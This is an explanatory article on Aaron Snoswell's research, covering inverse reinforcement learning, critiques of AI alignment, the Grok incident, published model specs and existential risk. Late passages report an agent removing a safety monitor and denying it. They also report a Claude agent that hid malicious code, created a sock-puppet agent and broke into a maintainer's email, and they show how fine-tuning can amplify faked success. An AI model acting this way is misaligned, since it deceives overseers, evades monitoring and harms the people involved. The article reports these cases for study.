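# Aaron Snoswell's work on AI values, reward learning and accountability

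## Learning what people want from what they do

Aaron Snoswell, a computer scientist, studies the accountability of AI systems as a senior research fellow at the Generative AI Lab of Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Brisbane. QUT's staff profile, *Dr Aaron Snoswell*, lists a first degree in mechatronic engineering and earlier industry work on medical devices, pilot and astronaut training, robotics and software. The University of Queensland awarded Snoswell a doctorate in 2022 for the thesis "Modelling and explaining behaviour with Inverse Reinforcement Learning". Snoswell worked on it in two schools, one of mathematics and physics and one of information technology and electrical engineering, according to *Aaron Snoswell*, the profile page of MINT, an affiliated research group. Snoswell then held a fellowship in computational law at the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making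 and Society (ADM+S), an Australian research centre. The centre's page, *Aaron Snoswell*, now lists Snoswell as an associate investigator.

Snoswell's doctoral papers date from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT, and deal with taxi drivers and simulated grids. They are about inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Much of the later difficulty with chatbots' "values" already appears in these papers, in a form simple enough to work through by hand.

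### Too many rewards fit the same behaviour

Reinforcement learning describes an actor who picks an action in each state. The environment then moves to a new state, either predictably or partly by chance. For a taxi driver, the state might be the current stretch of road and the action the turn at the next junction. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the record of one run, such as a single taxi trip. A reward function gives each state or action a number for how desirable it is to the actor.

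Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for the policy that collects the most reward over time. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from trajectories and looks for a reward function that would explain them. This is useful because people can often demonstrate a task well without being able to write down a formula for doing it well. Snoswell, Singh and Ye make this point about designing rewards for autonomous machines by hand in a talk abstract, *Maximum Entropy Approaches for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

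In the doctoral papers, the reward is a weighted sum of features, an assumption that keeps the search manageable. A feature is a measurable property of what happened, such as kilometres driven on highways. The reward of a whole trajectory τ is θ·φ(τ), the sum of its feature totals φ(τ), each multiplied by its weight in θ. Learning the reward function means finding θ.

The problem is ill-posed in the mathematical sense, because more than one reward can explain the same data. Suppose a driver always takes the highway. The driver may like speed, dislike traffic lights or follow the passenger's instructions, and a reward based on any of these motives would make the highway the best choice. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, because it makes every policy optimal. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant does not change which policy is best. Any IRL method therefore needs a further principle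 for choosing among the rewards that fit the data.

### The maximum-entropy answer

Snoswell worked with the principle of committing to as little as possible beyond the data. Many probability distributions over trajectories have the same average feature totals, φ̄, as the demonstrations. The maximum-entropy method picks the one with the greatest entropy, −Σ p(τ) ln p(τ), which measures how spread out a distribution is. Choosing a more concentrated distribution would mean assuming some regularity that the averages do not support.

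The solution takes only a few lines. The task is to maximise the entropy subject to two constraints: the probabilities sum to one, and the expected features equal φ̄. Attach a multiplier to each constraint, writing θ for those on the features and λ for the one on the sum, and set the derivative with respect to each p(τ) to zero. This gives −ln p(τ) − 1 + θ·φ(τ) + λ = 0, and hence

p(τ) = exp(θ·φ(τ)) / Z(θ),

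where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·φ(τ)) over all trajectories and makes the probabilities add up to one. The multipliers turn out to play the part of reward weights. Two trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. The demonstrator in this model is therefore someone who usually does well and sometimes errs, with large errors rarer than small ones.

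Fitting θ is then a matter of making the demonstrations as probable as possible. The average log-probability of a demonstration is θ·φ̄ − ln Z(θ), and its gradient is

φ̄ − E[φ(τ)],

the observed feature averages minus the averages that the current model predicts. If real drivers cover 6 km of a typical trip on highways and the model predicts 4, the weight on highways goes up. The process stops when the two agree. The function has no false peaks, so a single-reward model does not depend on where the search begins.

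This is a reasonable convention for choosing among rewards, but it adds no evidence about the demonstrator. If two features always occur together in the data, such as highways and high speed limits, the method cannot identify which of them the driver cares about.

### When the environment is random

The derivation above works when each action has only one possible outcome. When outcomes also depend on chance, pure entropy is the wrong quantity to maximise, because some trajectories are common simply as a result of how the environment works. Earlier work accounted for this by multiplying the environment's probabilities into the formula, but without a proper derivation. Snoswell supplied one in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), written with Surya Singh, a roboticist, and Nan Ye, a mathematician at the University of Queensland.

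Their starting point is a reference weight q(τ), the probability of the starting state times the probability of each change of state that followed, given the actions. They then look for the distribution that matches the observed features while departing as little as possible from q. The measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p(τ) ln(p(τ)/q(τ)). The same calculation with multipliers now gives

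p(τ) = q(τ) exp(θ·φ(τ)) / Z(θ),

with q(τ) inside the sum for Z(θ) as well. If the start is fixed and nothing is random, q is the same for every possible trajectory and the older formula comes back. The new derivation also brings a neighbouring method, relative entropy IRL, under the same roof, and it leads to a version of the algorithm for cases where nobody knows the probabilities of the environment.

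Suppose an actor can take a gamble with even odds, where winning gives a reward of one and losing gives zero. Once the actor has chosen to gamble, this formula puts the chance of winning at e/(e + 1), about 73 per cent, because the exponential factor changes the odds of the gamble as well as the probability of choosing it. Using such a model to infer preferences can therefore confuse luck with preference. A better derivation does not fix this, because the distortion is in the formula itself. Modelling only the actions, given the states the actor has met, keeps the odds even. The thesis also moved towards this approach, as the QUT profile lists "maximum conditional entropy" as one of the thesis's two settings.

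The other contribution of the 2020 paper is computational. The gradient requires the predicted feature averages, which are sums over every possible trajectory. With four actions and 20 steps there are already about 1.1 trillion action sequences. Snoswell, Singh and Ye reviewed the existing algorithms and software and found that these computed the required quantities only approximately. Their exact method works backwards from the end. Ignoring any discounting of later rewards, let Z₀(s) = 1 for every state, and let

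Zₙ(s) = Σ T(s, a, s′) exp(R(s, a, s′)) Zₙ₋₁(s′),

where the sum runs over actions a and next states s′, T is the probability of the move and R its reward. Each Zₙ(s) holds the total weight of all trajectories with n steps left, so no trajectory has to be listed. A matching pass forwards from the start then gives the averages.

Real demonstrations differ in length, and the running time of a basic version of the algorithm grows with the square of the longest demonstration's length. The authors reduced this to linear growth by padding short trajectories with dummy steps until all are equally long. In their experiments, the exact algorithm learned better rewards than the approximate ones and scaled to a large set of taxi records. The published version appeared at the 2020 IEEE Symposium Series on Computational Intelligence with an open implementation.

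### Several motives in one set of data

So far the method assumes that one reward function explains all the behaviour. If half the people in a group take route A nine times in ten and the other half take route B nine times in ten, each route gets half the trips. Under the exponential model, the gap in reward between two options is the logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other, so a single shared reward has a gap of ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. This implies that everyone is indifferent between the routes, although each person prefers one. Fitting a separate reward to each half of the group gives gaps of +ln 9 and −ln 9, or about 2.2 in each direction.

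The two rewards can be recovered only if the data show which choices belong together. With one unlabelled trip per person, the two camps and a group of indifferent people would leave identical records. Three trips per person are enough to separate them, because indifferent people would take the same route all three times in 25 per cent of cases, compared with 73 per cent in the divided group. In taxi data, a long trip with many turns serves the same purpose, because each turn is more evidence of the motive behind the whole trip.

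Multiple-intent IRL looks for such a set of rewards, together with the share of behaviour that each accounts for. The usual procedure is expectation maximisation (EM), a general statistical method that alternates between two steps. Monica Vroman and colleagues applied it to this problem in 2011, and Vroman (2014), in *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the wider approach the subject of a doctoral thesis. Given a current guess at the shares ρₖ and weights θₖ, the expectation step computes the probability that trajectory i came from motive k:

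uᵢₖ = ρₖ p(τᵢ | θₖ) / Σⱼ ρⱼ p(τᵢ | θⱼ).

The maximisation step sets each share to the average of its uᵢₖ and refits each reward with every trajectory weighted by uᵢₖ. In the two-route case, someone from the A camp goes A, A, B with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 and someone from the B camp does so with probability 0.009, so a traveller who took that sequence belongs to the A camp with probability 0.9.

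EM works by improving an initial guess, and its result depends heavily on that guess. If both rewards start with a gap of zero, every traveller looks equally likely to belong to either camp, so EM refits both rewards to the same evenly split data and both gaps stay at zero. To avoid poor starts, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) proposed in *LiMIIRL* that the trajectories be sorted into clusters by their features before EM begins. The sizes of the clusters give the starting shares. For each reward's starting weights, they tried both the average features of the cluster and the reward that best fits the cluster on its own.

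In the two-route case, travellers can first be sorted by whether they took route A at least twice in three trips. In the first cluster, 91 per cent of trips are by route A. This gives a gap of ln(0.91/0.09), about 2.3, which is already close to the true 2.2, so only a small correction is left for EM.

The paper also proves a bound for the version that starts from cluster averages. It concerns how far the memberships uᵢₖ shift, on average, in the first round of EM:

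ε = 2δ + (1 − δ) · 2(K − 1)/(β + K − 1).

Here K is the number of motives, δ is the share of trajectories that are untypical or in the wrong cluster, and β grows exponentially as the clusters move apart. With three motives, δ at 5 per cent and β at 100, the shift is at most about 0.14 on a scale that runs to 2. The paper calls such a start near-optimal, meaning that EM has almost converged, but EM can converge to a poor answer.

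### Measuring whether the learned rewards are right

To judge the learned rewards, Snoswell and colleagues start from an existing measure, the expected value difference, which is how much true reward an actor loses by acting optimally for the learned reward instead. An algorithm lists its rewards in arbitrary order, so they extend the measure to sets of rewards by finding the pairing of true and learned rewards with the smallest average loss, splitting rewards where the shares differ. Suppose a method learns both routes' rewards correctly but assigns 60 per cent of people to the A camp. A tenth of the population then has to be paired with the wrong reward, losing 2.2 each, which gives a score of 0.22. A perfect score of zero means that the learned rewards lead to the same best behaviour as the true ones, even if their exact numbers differ.

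They tested the method on ElementWorld, a simulated grid with lanes of different terrain. Each actor has to cross from bottom to top and prefers one terrain, where it loses 1 point per cell instead of the 10 it loses on the others. One move in ten goes astray at random. They ran the main experiment with three terrains and 100 demonstrations, and repeated it on 100 random grids. In a further comparison, they gave the algorithm the true labels. Lower is better in every column.

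| Starting point | EM rounds | Time (seconds) | Misfit to new behaviour | Clustering error | Reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters, best-fit rewards | 3.41 | 33.20 | 19.65 | 0.03 | 3.70 |
| Clusters, average features | 5.08 | 21.86 | 19.76 | 0.04 | 4.49 |
| Random | 17.22 | 136.58 | 20.05 | 0.13 | 6.75 |
| True labels supplied | – | – | 19.65 | 0.04 | 3.65 |

The last column, the reward error, matters most for anyone who wants to know what people value. The random start predicts new behaviour almost as well as the clustered starts, but its rewards are much further from the true ones. Someone who checked only the predictions would have little reason to suspect a problem. The confidence intervals on the reward error are wide and overlap slightly (2.6 to 4.8 for the best-fit start and 4.7 to 8.8 for the random one), so the size of the improvement is less certain than its direction.

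In further trials, assigning each trajectory to exactly one cluster generally worked better than splitting it across several, even when more random movement made the groups harder to tell apart. The method did worse than the version that had the labels when there were many terrains. On a simpler problem with two motives, where the algorithm already knew which trajectories came from the same actor, starting from clusters gave no statistically significant improvement.

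The taxi data, GPS records from Porto, Portugal, in 2013–14, were a harder test. They were mapped to 292,604 road segments and 594,933 possible turns, with 24 features covering road type, number of lanes and region of the city, scaled by distance. Nobody knew how many motives there were, but a preliminary clustering suggested about three. Starting from clusters with best-fit rewards, EM finished in 1.17 rounds on average, against 3.33 from a random start, and saved more than two hours of computing. Starting from average features took 4.17 rounds, slower than a random start, which the authors attributed to too much overlap between clusters. All three versions fitted held-out trips about equally well.

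Between 85 and 90 per cent of the drivers appeared to favour roads with higher speed limits, and most appeared to favour the northern and western suburbs. The authors suggest that a ring road through those suburbs may explain the second finding. If so, the drivers do not prefer the suburbs themselves, and the weight on "north" results from which features the model had available. The measure that worked on the grid cannot be used to check this, because there is no true set of rewards for Porto to compare against.

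### The main objection

The ring road is a mild case of a general difficulty, which an Oxford doctoral thesis, *Partial identifiability and misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, divides into two parts. First, the reward is only partly identifiable, meaning that several rewards fit even a perfectly known policy. Second, inferring a reward from behaviour requires a model of how people choose, which will be wrong in practice because the real relation between preference and behaviour is too complex for a simple model.

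Both parts show up in the two-route example. Odds of nine to one imply a reward gap of 2.2 only if people choose in proportion to exp(reward). If they are more careful and choose in proportion to exp(2 × reward), the same odds imply a gap of 1.1. A careless person with a strong preference can therefore choose the same way as a careful person with a weak one, and we can't tell from the odds who cares more. If the B camp wrongly believes that route A is closed, the method would still attribute their choice to a dislike of A, and would fail to predict what they do once somebody corrects them.

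More data of the same kind will not repair this. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recounts attempts to add detail to the models of choice or to learn those models from data, but it describes the standard models as misspecified in most applications. The broader *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) holds that neither partial identifiability nor misspecification can realistically be eliminated outside very narrow domains. It therefore works out exactly which errors each model tolerates. That seems the right response, since some ambiguities are harmless. For example, adding 100 points to both routes changes no decision.

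The methods can summarise behaviour compactly, predict more of it under similar conditions and show that a population contains different patterns of choice. They cannot establish why people act as they do without outside knowledge. In the taxi case it is unclear whose wants the rewards describe, since Snoswell and colleagues note that passengers may ask for the cheaper or the faster route. A reward function also doesn't show whether a want is a good one. In the 2021 paper, Snoswell and colleagues present their simple rewards as a tool for understanding behaviour, and they acknowledge in the appendix that sorting unlabelled people by their preferences carries a somewhat higher risk of surveillance than earlier methods did.

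### How reward learning reached chatbots

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is first pre-trained to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Fine-tuning is further training that changes how the model behaves. In one kind of fine-tuning, learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a reward model learns to score answers in line with those comparisons, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. Writers on machine ethics would class this method as "bottom-up", in contrast to "top-down" rules that developers set in advance.

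The evidence here is a stated judgement between two answers, where IRL in Snoswell's papers had only the trajectories. The mathematics is nearly the same. The usual choice for the reward model is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns pairwise choices into scores. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

As with the two routes, the gap in scores is the logarithm of the odds, and training moves the gap by the observed share of preferences minus the predicted share. Developers commonly add a penalty, of strength β, on the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original. The ideal result multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Snoswell, Singh and Ye derived the same form for trajectories in a random environment.

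The problem of mixed motives also carries over. Suppose 60 per cent of the people who compare answers choose the blunt one nine times in ten, and the other 40 per cent choose the gentle one just as often. Together they choose the blunt answer 58 per cent of the time, which implies a reward gap of about 0.32. If the original model was equally likely to give either answer and β is 0.1, the ideal fine-tuned model gives everyone the blunt answer about 96 per cent of the time.

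## What Snoswell thinks the idea of alignment leaves out

The formula in the last example gives how strongly to favour blunt answers once somebody has chosen the raters and the penalty β, but it can't settle whether the 40 per cent who wanted a gentler chatbot should have to put up with a blunt one. Snoswell (2023), in *What is 'AI alignment'?*, an essay for the academic news site The Conversation, argued that Silicon Valley's favourite way of thinking about AI safety leaves out questions like this.

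AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people want and expect. Snoswell divides the research into top-down rules, such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, and bottom-up attempts to infer human values from data, such as the inverse reinforcement learning in Snoswell's doctorate. Either way, someone has to define "human values" and decide which ones matter and what happens when people disagree.

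### A word with several meanings

Snoswell's first complaint is that alignment has no clear definition. Researchers aim at "provably beneficial" systems or at preventing human extinction, but a superintelligent AI could meet such goals and still do immense harm. This combines two complaints, because only the first goal is unclear. "Provably beneficial" doesn't specify who benefits, while preventing human extinction is a clear goal that leaves out every lesser disaster, such as a dictatorship that keeps its subjects alive.

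Some people close to the field also dislike the word "alignment". *The problem with the word alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the common view that teaching AI agents the right values is practically necessary to avoid a takeover and practically sufficient for a good future. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* partly addresses the problem by separating intent alignment (the AI behaves as intended) from value alignment (the AI acts in accordance with someone's values). A translation app, for example, needs only intent alignment. The distinction also clarifies Snoswell's worry, because a system with perfect intent alignment serves its operator whatever the operator intends.

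The essay is weaker where it describes alignment research as mostly concerned with hypothetical future systems. A week earlier, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) had named learning from human feedback as one of the company's current alignment techniques, and OpenAI was already using it to train ChatGPT. In *Normative conflicts and shallow AI alignment*, the philosopher Raphaël Millière (2025) treats alignment as a problem with today's language models. Developers fine-tune these models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and attackers exploit conflicts between these goals, for example by putting a dangerous request in a story about saving a life so that a refusal looks unhelpful. Millière concludes that fine-tuning reinforces shallow habits of behaviour and does not give models a real capacity to weigh one norm against another.

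Snoswell's essay lists misuse, bias and labour exploitation among the concrete issues that talk of alignment neglects. But Millière's subject is misuse, so the contrast between alignment and concrete issues doesn't hold for misuse, at least.

### Labour, data and profit

Snoswell puts more weight on the second premise, that AI is social as well as technical. Making it safe would mean dealing with the political economy of AI development, exploitative labour practices, misappropriated data and ecological damage. It would also mean being honest about how AI is likely to be used, such as for authoritarian surveillance, and about who will profit, mainly entrenched technology companies.

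These harms are hard to dispute, but it is less clear that they count against alignment. A company could pay its data workers well and still train a model that deceives its users, or exploit its workers and produce a model that does exactly what people ask. Progress on one problem doesn't solve the other, and a field of research isn't defective because it covers only one of them.

Snoswell's better argument is about attention. Talk of alignment makes AI companies look like the public's guardians against rogue AI, although the same companies develop the systems that may do the harm. OpenAI did write that its superalignment work would add to existing efforts against misuse, economic disruption, disinformation, bias and overreliance, but that list leaves out labour practices, the use of other people's data and ecological harm. The omission fits Snoswell's complaint, though it doesn't show that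 alignment research took money or staff from other work.

### Who chooses the values

The third premise is about power. If alignment is a technical problem, technologists end up deciding which risks and values count. Snoswell thinks public debate and democratic institutions should decide. The essay also describes alignment researchers as a narrow group, with few women or people from marginalised groups. Many have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, or to the rationalists, a related community that took up the dangers of AI early.

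Some people do hold the view that Snoswell criticises. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom calling alignment "a technical problem". OpenAI described aligning superintelligence as "fundamentally a machine learning problem", although the company also wrote that managing the risks would take new institutions for governance.

Carrying out the result of a public debate still takes technical work. Suppose a parliament took up the case of the blunt and gentle answers. Letting the majority decide would require one reward function, while entitling each user to the style they prefer would require several, plus a way to work out which one fits the user. The second option poses a problem close to that of mixed motives in Snoswell's doctoral papers. Somebody then has to train the model and check that it does what parliament decided. Millière's attacks matter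 here too, since a law against dangerous advice achieves little if users can still get that advice from the model with a well-told story.

The premise therefore holds as a claim about who should decide, but it is not a reason to do less technical work. Snoswell also warns against trying to "solve" safety by gathering feedback from a broader pool of people. The arithmetic supports this warning, since more raters might move the split from 60–40 to 55–45 but would not settle how to combine the two camps' views. The essay also doesn't say which democratic institution should settle this for products that people use under many different governments.

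### The superalignment plan

OpenAI's plan was the essay's main example of alignment gone wrong. The company wanted to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run it on vast computing power to align systems much smarter than people. The team would first develop a training method in which AI systems help to evaluate other AI systems on tasks that humans find hard to judge. It would then search automatically for problematic behaviour and for problems in the model's internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its techniques detected them. OpenAI promised the project 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured and set a four-year deadline.

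Snoswell pointed out that OpenAI would first have to align the AI that does the alignment research, and called the plan a "hare-brained" way of postponing a meta-ethical question. The circularity is less damaging than it sounds. OpenAI was betting that people can check an AI about as capable as they are, even if they can't check one far more capable, and much of the plan consisted of ways to do the checking. The meta-ethical objection is harder to answer, because OpenAI wanted superintelligent systems to follow "human intent" and did not say whose.

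The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved its work to other research teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sources told Fortune (2024) that the team never received the computing power it was promised, and five people familiar with its work supported Leike's account of the shortage. This is good evidence for Snoswell's second premise, because commercial priorities deprived a technical programme of resources before anyone could find out whether it worked.

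The idea outlasted the team. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment at OpenAI and recently joined its board, thinks no current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Patel (2026), summarising the interview in *Paul Christiano*, says the hope is that AI systems will find the solution themselves, which is roughly the scheme Snoswell mocked, though now held with less confidence.

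At the end of the essay, Snoswell concedes that alignment research may well be useful and says the problem is the framing. A grant from OpenAI supported Snoswell's later work on whether language models reason well about morals, which would count as alignment research under most definitions.

### Four ways to shape a chatbot

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted pro-Nazi remarks. Snoswell used the episode in *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?* to explain how developers put values into a chatbot. InDaily reprinted the essay on 16 July 2025 as *What the Grok drama reveals about AI training*.

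Developers begin with the pre-training data, which they filter and weight. OpenAI trained GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, on Wikipedia up to six times more than on other datasets because it considered Wikipedia higher quality. Grok's data include posts from X. Musk also asked X users for facts that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", though Snoswell notes that nobody outside xAI knows whether it used the replies.

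In the next stage, fine-tuning, developers write manuals of preferred ethical stances, and human reviewers or AI systems score the chatbot's answers against them. The method therefore combines top-down rules with bottom-up feedback. Snoswell cites a Business Insider investigation that found xAI had told its human "AI tutors" to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture".

Snoswell's third lever is the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. xAI publishes Grok's, which at the time included instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The last lever is guardrails, filters that block certain requests or answers. OpenAI says it doesn't permit ChatGPT to produce hateful or violent content, and the Chinese model DeepSeek censors discussion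 of Tiananmen Square.

The levers work at different speeds, which helps in judging what went wrong. Pre-training a large model takes months, while a developer can rewrite a system prompt in minutes. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) reports that xAI added the line about political incorrectness over the 4 July weekend and that the antisemitic posts followed. Snoswell reasonably calls the prompt a likely key factor, but it may not have been the only one. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, an outside researcher said that without seeing the training data it was hard to be sure whether they had grown more hateful. Musk blamed the model for being "too eager to please and easy to manipulate" (Full Fact, *How to stop AI chatbots going rogue*, 2025). If so, Grok was more like Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users manipulated into racism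 in 2016, than Snoswell allows. But eagerness to please is also a product of training, so Musk's account doesn't rule out the design as a cause.

### From choices to ideology

Snoswell concludes from Grok that every major AI system reflects its creator's worldview, that no AI is unbiased, and that the real difference between companies is how openly they say whose values they encode.

The four levers show that every chatbot reflects choices, but those choices don't necessarily express a worldview. OpenAI's preference for Wikipedia was a judgement about quality, and a developer might also choose a dataset because it is cheap or legally safe. Snoswell suggests that when other companies' chatbots misfire, the cause may be leadership views, corporate risk aversion, regulatory pressure or accident. Only the first is an ideology in the usual sense. It is also hard to infer a company's beliefs from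 its chatbot's behaviour, because different beliefs can produce the same behaviour, just as taxi drivers with different motives can take the same route.

If "ideology" covers any set of priorities, the claim is true of every chatbot and doesn't distinguish Grok. If it means a political programme, the claim needs the kind of evidence that exists for xAI, such as its instructions to tutors. Snoswell's closing line, that AI systems differ in how clearly we can see their biases, also ignores the size of those biases. A chatbot that praises Hitler in public is worse than one with a mild, hidden preference for cautious answers, even though its fault is easier to see.

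### What the published documents disclose

Snoswell accused Musk's rivals of pretending to be neutral while secretly embedding their values. "Secretly" was already too strong in July 2025. Anthropic had published a first "constitution" for its chatbot, Claude, in May 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026). OpenAI also had a public rulebook, the Model Spec, and had presented a new version in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* earlier in 2025.

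A later episode is more favourable to Snoswell. Late in 2025 a user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its core values that was not in its system prompt. According to Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the text in training. Anthropic released the full version on 21 January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that it plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes the model's behaviour. For some weeks, then, the public knew only through a leak about a text this important to a public product.

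OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company made the change because more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't address. OpenAI is also fairly direct about whose values come first. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work subject to both. As written, the Spec gives Snoswell much of what he asked for in the Grok essay.

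A model can still depart from the Spec, however. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that a week earlier the company had described one of its agents removing a safety monitor and then denying it. The Spec is also least informative where values conflict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, observes that few people would object to any of the five values, that they often conflict, and that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to help with hard cases. Mowshowitz also found that OpenAI had removed instructions for the model to love humanity and be curious, which it described as retiring style guidance. Whether a chatbot should love humanity is surely a question of values, and readers could notice the change only because both versions were public.

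Openness had the same use in the Grok case. xAI's published prompt did not prevent the posts, but it let outsiders find and date a probable cause. They could only guess about the training data, which xAI had not published. Openness does little to address the third premise of the 2023 essay. OpenAI has asked members of the public where they disagree with the new Spec, yet Mowshowitz notes that the highest-ranking instructions can still come only from the Spec, and OpenAI decides what goes into it.

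### Existential risk

In October 2025 The Conversation asked five academics whether AI poses an existential risk. Three, including Snoswell, said no, and two said yes (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025, *Does AI pose an existential risk?*). Snoswell's answer combines a forecast about the technology with a claim about where risk comes from, which need to be tested separately.

In the forecast, current systems are "stochastic parrots", programs that string words together by probability without understanding them. Snoswell called this foundation brittle and "incompatible with reasoned thought", and described recent gains as "incremental and unsustainable". He allowed that some future technology could change the assessment.

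This forecast did not hold up well over the following year. In the same month, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent. By November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent, according to results that Anthropic released with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The top score had risen sixteenfold in 13 months, which is too fast to call incremental. Anthropic also reports that the model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI appeared that November too. In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, and the main result has a computer-checked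 proof, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

A proof's validity doesn't depend on how its author arrived at it, so "incompatible with reasoned thought" is no longer an accurate description of what these systems produce. The forecast's allowance for future technology also makes it hard to defend, because Millière was already discussing language models built for reasoning in July 2025. "Brittle" and "unreliable" have held up better, since Claude Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional standard on more than half of the freelance projects.

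Snoswell also claims that all AI risks ultimately stem from human choices, so the remedy is better leaders, institutions and governance. Even if this is true, it doesn't support the answer "no". Seyedali Mirjalili, another of the five, answers "yes" because he too worries mainly about what people will do with AI, through militarisation and surveillance. Snoswell's 2023 essay compared the case for alignment to Pascal's wager, in which the mere possibility of heaven and hell is reason enough to believe in God. That comparison fits people who think a catastrophe barely possible, but Niusha Shafiabady, also one of the five, cites surveys in which machine-learning researchers gave a median chance of about 5 per cent for an extinction-level outcome this century.

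Christiano's estimate is far higher. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that, in lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he put the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. This is one expert's judgement, and there are no past takeovers to check it against, but the mechanism behind it is easier to examine. Training rewards a model for scoring well, which is different from helping people, and models are learning to game the grading. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, recounts Christiano's example from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a task. When the project's human maintainer stood in its way, the agent hid what it had done, created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user to vouch for the code, and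 broke into the maintainer's email.

The formula for fine-tuning shows how training can produce such behaviour without anybody wanting it. Suppose a model fakes success on a task once in 10,000 attempts before fine-tuning and otherwise does honest work, and the grader mistakenly scores the faked result one point higher than honest work. With β at 0.1, ideal fine-tuning multiplies the odds of faking by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the model then fakes success about 69 per cent of the time. The developers chose the grader and the penalty, so human choices lie behind the result, as Snoswell says. But the developers may have had good intentions and missed the flaw in the grader.

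In this example the risk is in the trained model, and a regulator would need technical tools to find it. That conflicts with Snoswell's claim that existential risks "aren't lurking in the code". But Christiano also wants human decisions to play a part, and hopes governments will sharply slow AI development. He and Snoswell disagree about whether good institutions would be enough while nobody knows how to train a system that reliably does what its makers intend.

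## Testing whether language models reason well about morals

Training a model to behave well requires a way to tell whether it does. Snoswell worked on this problem with philosophers from the MINT group at the Australian National University, mainly Daniel Kilov and Seth Lazar. OpenAI paid for part of the work through an industry grant for "Agentic Evaluations" in 2024–2025.

In *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar divide moral competence into understanding moral reasons and acting on that understanding. They concentrate on understanding, although they say they ultimately care about behaviour. Understanding begins with moral sensitivity, the ability to pick out which facts of a situation matter morally. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), the companion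 experimental paper that Snoswell co-wrote, gives the example of a passer-by who finds someone injured in the street and notices the injury but ignores the day of the week.

Both abilities differ from predicting what people will say is right. Kilov and colleagues draw an analogy with a system that perfectly predicts people's answers to mathematical questions. It would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that multiplying always makes a number bigger, and it would need no mathematical knowledge.

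### What 69 evaluations measured

Snoswell and colleagues collected 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 that tested language models on moral questions. In 66 of them (96 per cent) the test cases were fixed, so newer models' training data may include them. Models had to give verdicts in all but one paper, and 52 papers (75 per cent) compared the verdicts with a "ground truth", such as answers from crowd workers or experts. Only 33 required the model to justify its verdict, and none checked whether the justification was the real basis for the verdict. Three (4 per cent) tested whether a model can tell that it needs more information.

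Snoswell and colleagues worry most about what information the models are given. Of the twenty-three papers that tested in some form whether models weigh the relevant facts, they found only one, an interactive test from 2021, that gave models raw information to sift. In the others, whoever wrote the case had already left out nearly everything irrelevant. They describe this as doing "99% of the work" for the model and grading it on the rest. The figure is rhetorical, and it remains to be shown that sifting out irrelevant facts is hard for a language model.

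### Reasonable answers instead of right ones

The authors also object to measuring models against ground truth. Drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls, they argue that reasonable people disagree on most moral problems above a certain level of complexity. A researcher who wants one correct answer from people who disagree has to combine their judgements, and the result depends on the method used.

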